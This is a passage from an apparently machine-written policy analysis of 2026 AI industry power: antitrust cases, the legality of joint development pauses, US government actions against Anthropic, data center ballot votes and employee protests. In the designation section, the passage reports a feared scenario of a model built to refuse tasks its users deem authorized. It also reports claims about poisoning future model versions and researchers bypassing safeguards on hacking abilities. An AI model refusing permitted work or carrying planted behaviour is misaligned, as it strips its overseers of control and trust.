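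The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The FTC's study of the US partnerships ended with a report and no lawsuit.

The AI Now Institute says that in the Mistral case the CMA "simply threw in the towel." It argues that even an agency willing to treat a partnership as a merger would struggle to challenge it, because conventional analysis depends on finding a large share of a well-defined market. A cloud company's stake in a model developer may not increase its share of any market.

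This criticism has some merit, but the decisions on influence were not obviously wrong. OpenAI later signed cloud deals with Microsoft's competitors, which it could hardly have done if Microsoft had controlled it. The larger gap in the law is that a supplier can have substantial leverage through contracts and computing power without having what a merger regulator would recognize as influence.

Customers have had little more success in court. In October 2025 ChatGPT subscribers filed a proposed class action, *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation*, alleging that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was anticompetitive. A federal judge in California has since dismissed the antitrust claim over Microsoft's cloud exclusivity but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

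### Investigations of Nvidia and Arm

Investigators are also looking at how dominant chip companies behave. Stan describes a Justice Department investigation of Nvidia, begun under President Biden, that covers the company's investments in other companies and whether it pressured chip buyers. France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its own long-running Nvidia case was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

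Nvidia has about 86 percent of the accelerator market, which would probably be enough for a court to find monopoly power if the judge accepted AI accelerators as a separate market. Nvidia could reply that Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and that sales figures may not include those chips. The government would still have to prove that Nvidia excluded competitors. It would be strong evidence if Nvidia gave scarce chips first to customers who promised not to buy from AMD. Evidence that customers prefer Nvidia because its software works better would not show that Nvidia broke the law.

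The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, according to Bologa. Many companies build data center processors from Arm's blueprints, and Arm now competes with them by selling its own. It could charge rivals more for the blueprints or give them new designs later than its own engineers. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, owns most of Arm, so a finding against Arm could have effects beyond the chip market.

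### Could developers lawfully agree to pause?

The cases so far are about companies that might compete too little with each other or too hard against smaller rivals. Agreements to pace AI development raise a different problem, because developers would be choosing to compete less in order to make AI safer.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. Some kinds of agreement so rarely have any benefit that they are illegal per se, meaning courts will not consider justifications for them. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements to limit output are usually treated the same way.

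A joint pause looks a lot like an output limit, since competitors would promise each other not to develop or release products for a while. Felstead finds that the legal danger depends on how they arrange it:

- If each developer decides for itself to pause, under public pressure but without promising anything to the others, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, as in one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
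- If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could find it illegal per se.

The features that make a pause among developers work also make it easier to prosecute. Developers will trust a pause only if it comes with firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and consequences for cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer can use these to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

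Even if a court did not treat the case as a per se violation, the defense might still fail. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for customers. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But this is a difference of degree, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer.

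The cost of losing could be enormous, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their damages. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had made 10 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for a year (invented figures), the developers would owe:

10 million × $2 × 12 × 3 = $720 million

Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, gives the examples of joint testing, shared reports of accidents and near misses, and common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further.

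He also discusses a promise in OpenAI's charter, an early statement of its principles. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but helping would require the rival's consent, which might turn an admirable promise into an illegal agreement. The terms are so vague that the promise's legality may never be tested.

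### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Six days earlier, Amodei had called for pacing in an essay, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the same day. The plaintiffs say that this public support formed an illegal agreement among the companies to slow down, and that slowing down would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

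The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to collective restraint, which their complaint calls a "shortcut". As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior AI employees acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

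The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, but four executives can praise the same idea on social media without promising each other anything. The July statement asked governments to act, which the plaintiffs say is allowed. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Anthropic was reported in November to be developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, which makes it harder to argue that it had conspired to slow down.

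No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. The lawsuit may still discourage cooperation, because the companies' lawyers can now cite a suit brought over a few public statements, and a signed agreement would be much easier to challenge than those statements.

### The waiver debate

Amodei had foreseen this problem in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least permit them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

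A waiver from the administration would only partly protect the companies. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still do so. Only Congress can grant an exemption that binds everyone. Senators Banks and Schiff, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced a bill in July that would exempt AI developers when they share information about threats (Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The bill would not authorize a joint pause, because agreeing not to build a dangerous model goes well beyond sharing a warning about one.

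The companies seem to have asked for more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

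The Open Markets Institute disagrees with the Trump administration about a great deal, but it is just as suspicious of the request for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, two of its writers, Hanley and Rao (2026), call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. One risk of an exemption is that developers discussing when a model is safe enough to release would also learn when their competitors planned to release theirs, and could use this to avoid competing on price.

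Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He suggests narrower changes, some of which need no new law:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that qualifying joint research gets the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. The act now excludes agreements to restrict output. An amendment could allow them for specific safety triggers, for a limited time and subject to review.
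- It could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.
- The agencies could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and say which safety work is acceptable.
- Developers could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask in advance whether it would object.

New guidelines are the most likely of these. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old ones, and in February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to write replacements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include clear protection for AI safety and cybersecurity work. A former FTC general counsel, writing for the Mercatus Center, welcomed the inquiry.

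Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One of the two positions it offered was that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles can handle such cases. The contributors also weighed whether the agencies should give clearer guidance.

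Existing law is more likely to allow joint testing than a coordinated pause. Guidance cannot change the Sherman Act and does not bind judges. Developers could avoid the problem by persuading Congress to order a slowdown, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Enforcers have not committed to a position. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, one senior US official said they needed to hear more about proposed collaborations before judging them. The headline indicates that Europe's chief enforcer sees competition as part of the protection against dangerous AI.

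### What the law leaves alone

A monopoly is legal in the United States if a company wins it with a better product, good management or luck. The Supreme Court said in 2004 that charging monopoly prices is lawful too, because the chance to earn them encourages innovation. If Anthropic keeps receiving most of what businesses spend on models because its models are the best, a court has no illegal conduct to forbid. The same is true if a company leads only because it can afford more chips than anyone else. Separating cloud providers from model developers across the industry, as some antimonopoly advocates propose, would almost certainly take a new statute.

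American judges also cannot reach several of the most concentrated parts of the AI stack. A court could fine ASML or TSMC if there were evidence that it had abused its position, but the court could not create a second company able to make the same machines or chips. China's restrictions on gallium are acts of a government, which antitrust law does not cover.

Competition law also protects much of the industry's political activity. In the 1950s, a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt competing trucking companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that asking the government for such laws did not violate the Sherman Act, even if the railroads' only aim was to destroy their competitors. AI companies may therefore lobby together for federal preemption or an antitrust exemption without violating the Act.

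The agencies are also open to political pressure because the president appoints their leaders. When asked about Hugging Face in October, the Justice Department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence," the president's term for AI.

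## Whether governments command the developers or depend on them

Twice in 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic without first asking Congress or a court, using methods much faster than an antitrust case. Both episodes are evidence against the claim that AI companies have become too powerful for the state to control. But officials also kept trying to obtain the technology they were restricting, which suggests that the government needs it.

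### The supply-chain-risk designation

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

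On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second as indispensable. Amodei refused. The government then took four measures, which have fared differently in court:

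| Measure | Effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| Hegseth's directive, February 27 | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful, because no statute allows it |
| Designation under a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Kept Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems | Unlawful |
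| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Let the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defense work | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California decided the first three on August 27. The procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The government's whole case was a four-page memo, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so the government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin also cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, in which he said the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

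An appeals court in Washington ruled on the remaining designation on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). That fear does not depend on access to a deployed model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

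The Pentagon can therefore stop using Claude, but it cannot lawfully order its contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures together could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could earn from the Pentagon agreement. Much of the government's leverage thus came from its power over Anthropic's other customers.

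### The Commerce Department letter

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license to export either model or give any foreign national access. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Fortune, 2026). In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company did not comply (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, 2026).

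Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same night. The company said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Officials acted after another US company told them that researchers had found a way around safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling such concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. Anthropic was able to resist that informal pressure but obeyed a formal order within hours.

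Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also used a regulation that lets his department require a license when a product might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds both uses new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

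An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but Lutnick ended the controls before any reported ruling. On June 26 he let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days. In return, Anthropic had promised to develop safety protocols with officials for existing and later models, and to tell them about any malicious use it found. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026).

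OpenAI complied without such a letter. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told officials who they were.

### What governments need from the companies

The government could not stop using Claude immediately. Trump gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges interfering with "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). That month, the National Security Agency and NASA began using an earlier version of Mythos, according to news reports Lin cited.

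The government could still replace one developer, because others wanted the work. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic and accepted the "any lawful purpose" wording. The government depends on frontier developers as a group more than on any one of them. If they had all kept Anthropic's two restrictions, Hegseth would have had to accept them, try to compel a company to drop them, or do without frontier models.

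Officials also rely on companies to learn what models can do. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. But in June a company gave the warning about the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff then went to Washington to meet Commerce officials. In *Locked Down*, a commentary on government control of AI, Leicht says Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its filters for dangerous requests before officials accepted Fable's release. He thinks independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit research group, have most of the expertise outside the developers. Under the White House accord, the companies choose their own auditors.

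AI investment gives governments another reason for caution. An industry's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. If investment in computers and software makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows by 25 percent, it adds:

0.04 × 25 percent = 1 percentage point

The economist Jason Furman calculated that such investment, about 4 percent of US GDP, accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. Not all of it was for AI, and he thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the growth. Still, a president who shut down a leading developer for a year would risk a slump in investment and share prices, a much greater risk than the 18-day shutdown of two models carried.

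Other governments have less influence over American developers. In June their citizens lost access to Fable and Mythos because of a decision in Washington. The European Union can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, but it cannot make Anthropic serve European hospitals if the US government forbids it. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage because they are home to ASML and TSMC, though using it would hurt their own most important companies. Sam Altman has proposed an American-led international body to set standards for safety testing, which might give allies a say in the standards but not control over access to models.

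### Why state command can concentrate power

A company can check a government's power by refusing its requests. With a capable model, an official who wanted to monitor millions of Americans might need only a contract and one willing supplier instead of a large staff. A developer can build the model but has no police and no power to punish. An executive branch that can direct a few developers without new laws combines these powers, and might hold more power than either side had alone. This is one way a small group could get the exclusive access to AI that researchers fear in coup scenarios.

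Having several developers protects the public from this only if they can withstand the consequences of refusing. The other developers could see from Hegseth's threat how they might be punished for refusing, and from OpenAI's deal what a company could gain by agreeing. The American Prospect describes the result as government by impulse and deal, with contracts for companies that comply and penalties for those that resist.

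Leicht expects the government's control to grow mostly through informal requests. Developers comply because they fear harsher measures, and because many are alarmed by their own models. When a company agrees to delay a release, as OpenAI did, it has no order to challenge in court. The June executive order also gives the NSA a large part in deciding which models raise national security concerns, and lets officials examine them before release. Leicht thinks officials could delay a model by taking longer to test it. If the reasons for a delay are classified, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was a response to a real danger or a political favor.

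He does not think the officials are malicious, and he considers many of their security concerns justified. New restrictions may each be sensible, but together they could give intelligence agencies or political appointees control of the most capable AI.

### Elected officials and unelected executives

Defenders of the government reply that, unlike the companies, it answers to voters. Announcing the designation, Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Voters can replace a president's party but not Amodei, and the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board choose their own successors. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of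 its technology.

This is a strong argument against letting a company decide how a country fights, but a weaker one against a company that declines to sell something. Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. A refusal becomes a veto only if no other company can do the work, so the argument would be stronger if there were fewer developers. Amodei also believed that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Congress could settle the matter by deciding which uses should be lawful.

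Voters also need to know what officials have done, because an election every four years is a poor check on instructions the public cannot read. The terms of the June letter became public through Anthropic and reporters who had seen a copy, and Congress had voted on neither the letter nor the designation. Leicht writes that the administration later refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models.

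Emergencies may still call for action that no law anticipated. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke gave the example of pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. *The Captured Exception*, a commentary on the June letter by harmoniousdiscourse, recalls Locke's warning that good rulers who use such power well set precedents for worse ones. The essay argues that officials' discretion is acceptable if it is structured, published and open to review. It also complains that Washington left Anthropic's competitors alone, which was true for only two weeks.

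### What would make command safer

A statute could define when the government may block a model, using the same test for every developer. It could also require officials to publish their reasons, and could make emergency orders expire unless a court approved them. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

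A bad statute could give officials broad powers that they now only claim to have. Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, such as the FRONTIER Act, because laws written in a panic tend to strengthen the executive. His example is the PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks. He would also protect whistleblowers, keep civilian agencies involved and give independent evaluators a formal role, so that intelligence agencies would not be the only ones able to judge a model.

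Courts would need to act faster. On March 26, Lin first blocked the measures against Anthropic, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and her final ruling took six months. The June controls lasted 18 days, long enough for the government to win concessions from Anthropic. The 2018 export law also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions as arbitrary. People can still claim that an official exceeded the law or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to make.

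The most important pending decision is whether the full Washington appeals court will grant Anthropic's October 13 request to rehear the designation case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes any US company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the ruling stands, a developer that wants to keep limits on military use will have to weigh the loss of all its defense work, including work through other contractors.

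## Who holds public attention, and what public pressure has changed

Governments are only one of the outside checks on AI companies. Residents can vote against data centers, employees can quit, and customers can cancel their subscriptions. Most of these people learn about AI from the news, and the companies supply much of that news.

### How companies shape the debate

During the 1968 US presidential election, researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. Their answers closely matched how much news coverage each issue got. McCombs and Shaw called this agenda-setting. A reader who disagrees with every article on a subject may still come to think the subject is important.

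AI executives are unusually good at getting coverage. MIT Technology Review has described Anthropic's messaging as a master class in "narrative capture," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers' abilities, had already begun. Another co-founder, Chris Olah, told Pope Leo XIV that the company had found evidence of introspection in its models, and internal states that function like joy and fear. Many researchers would scoff at that claim, but few of them have access to such prominent audiences.

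A warning that AI could transform the world also implies that the company building it is worth a lot of money. But such warnings can also hurt the company. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The government unlawfully retaliated against the company in February, which shows that this risk was real.

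Companies and their executives also pay for issue campaigns. In November 2025 Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to the super PAC network Leading the Future, announced $10 million of advertising for a single national AI policy. Anthropic is funding public education from the other side through its $40 million for Public First Action. People who see the ads may not know that the AI industry paid for them.

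The best-known counts of the industry's share of research and news coverage are old. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that industry hired about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one industry author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies made nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024, though universities still produced the most highly cited papers.

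J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These proportions could be quite different today, because the articles appeared four years before ChatGPT and reporters have since written a great deal about lawsuits, lost jobs and fights over data centers.

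Some AI companies have financial ties to the media. Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and later merged it into his AI company, so SpaceX now owns both a frontier developer and a social network. OpenAI pays news organizations, including News Corp, to use their articles. The News Corp deal, made in 2024, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. There is little evidence that coverage has softened, though an editor might hesitate to offend such a large customer. TIME has licensed its archive to OpenAI but still published *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), which covers voters' anger about data centers and the poor results of pro-AI super PACs.

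Companies may have more influence through the data they keep to themselves. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT drew on about 1.5 million conversations that outside researchers cannot obtain. In December 2025, developers scored an average of about 40 out of 100 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 the year before, although its questions had also become harder. Developers revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their products affect people after release. Critics trying to show that a product does harm must often rely on court records, leaks or the company's own reports.

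### Data centers on the ballot

Data centers are easier for the public to judge because people live next to them. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and limited data center development in 40 of those votes. By November 13, voters had limited development in 46 of the year's 47 measures, according to McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

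The measures varied a great deal. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, sorted 50 that were on ballots or scheduled for 2026:

| Type | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoriums | 24 | Prohibits data centers or pauses permits, usually for 180 days or a year |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Tells officials what residents want, without binding them |
| Specific projects | 9 | Approves or rejects the zoning, bonds or development agreement for a named site |
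| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Sets conditions, such as a public vote on large projects |

Many of the bans apply only to data centers that need more than 25 megawatts of electricity, so they mainly affect the huge sites that hyperscalers build. In Ohio, which had 21 of the November measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury adopted these bans, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

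Piqua's voters went further and recalled their mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a $1 billion Meta data center (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The recall gives officials in other towns a personal reason to be careful about backing data centers.

The 40-to-1 result exaggerates how one-sided opinion is, because opponents put most of these questions on the ballot. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures in September, 31 of them from citizen petitions. Towns content with their data centers had no reason to hold a vote. Still, opposition is broad. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

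Voters were mostly trying to protect their towns. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land. Jamil Davis, who organizes Black voters in northern Florida, says in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) that utility bills and data centers come up almost every time he knocks on a door. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Musk's xAI site. These are good reasons to vote against a data center, but the votes are weak evidence of whether people want fewer AI developers or safer models.

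State governments have also started to act. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data center moratorium, and communities then turned to local ballots, according to MultiState. New York has since begun a moratorium on new hyperscale sites, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this and several other early restrictions. Six weeks before the election in Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to halt data center permits, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

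Projects have also stalled without a vote. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The second-quarter total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, but that was more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in those months (TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026)). A delayed project may still open, and some of these might have stalled anyway, because a new site can wait years for electricity. Even so, local opposition has affected the industry more than any other kind of public pressure.

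Public pressure has not necessarily made the industry less concentrated. The nation's first anti-data-center referendum, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, restricted future data centers when the city already had a large project under way (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). If new sites become scarce, companies that already have them gain an advantage over newcomers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also look for land in dozens of states and countries, which a smaller cloud company may not be able to afford.

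Courts may strike down some of the restrictions. Business groups sued one city for putting a referendum on its ballot. The judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result could be invalidated, as Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reported.

### Employees who sign letters or quit

AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of top researchers, so those researchers ought to have leverage. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so the signers were a minority of the industry's staff.

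The government has not started such an effort. The subscribers suing four AI companies now cite the letter as evidence, which its signers are unlikely to have wanted.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got far more attention. He announced on X on September 9 that he had left because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew when AI executives called for a slowdown. Amodei published his call three days after Coxon's post, and the White House accord followed on September 29.

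Amodei and the administration were reacting to the summer's safety failures as well as to Coxon. Coxon probably affected the timing and made it harder for executives to stay silent. The accord that followed is voluntary, which is much less than a person worried about extinction would want.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

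Bengio's advice involves a trade-off. A researcher who leaves deprives the company of scarce skills and can speak more freely. But the colleagues who stay may care less about safety, and the researcher can no longer object when managers meet to decide whether to release a model. Leaving works best if many people do it together, but a stock market listing gives employees with shares a strong reason to stay.

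When employees win a change in company policy, the company can reverse it at any time. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

### The November statement and a boycott

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company."

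*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three more specific charges from the center. The center says that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a strength, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is hard to dispute. The third fits the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, though the company has supported other safety laws.

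The signers include the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has long warned about extinction from AI. Other signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. The two co-founders may have commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic.

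That breadth is also a weakness. Soares and Verdon can agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with so much power, but Soares wants AI development to stop and Verdon wants it to speed up. The statement asks readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but names no law, safeguard or investor decision that would satisfy its signers.

The statement did not stop the share sale, which raised a record $81 billion the next day (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). The shares ended their first day about 17 percent above the offering price. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day, and Coxon spoke to them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November 28 the company's value had fallen from $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion. There is no sign that the statement caused the fall.

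Anthropic has answered its critics mostly in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" on safety and remained true to its vision. At the Nasdaq, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). Neither answer explains why the company gave up its pause commitments. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei proposed much stricter legislation and disclosed a six-week training delay. He may have been responding partly to the signers, but he was also repairing the damage from the draft bill and continuing an argument he had begun in September.

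The statement singled out Anthropic, the developer that talks most about safety, although the statement's introduction says Anthropic's rivals are racing too. A campaign against a company's reputation has the most effect when customers and employees chose the company for that reputation, so a similar campaign against Meta or SpaceX would have less effect.

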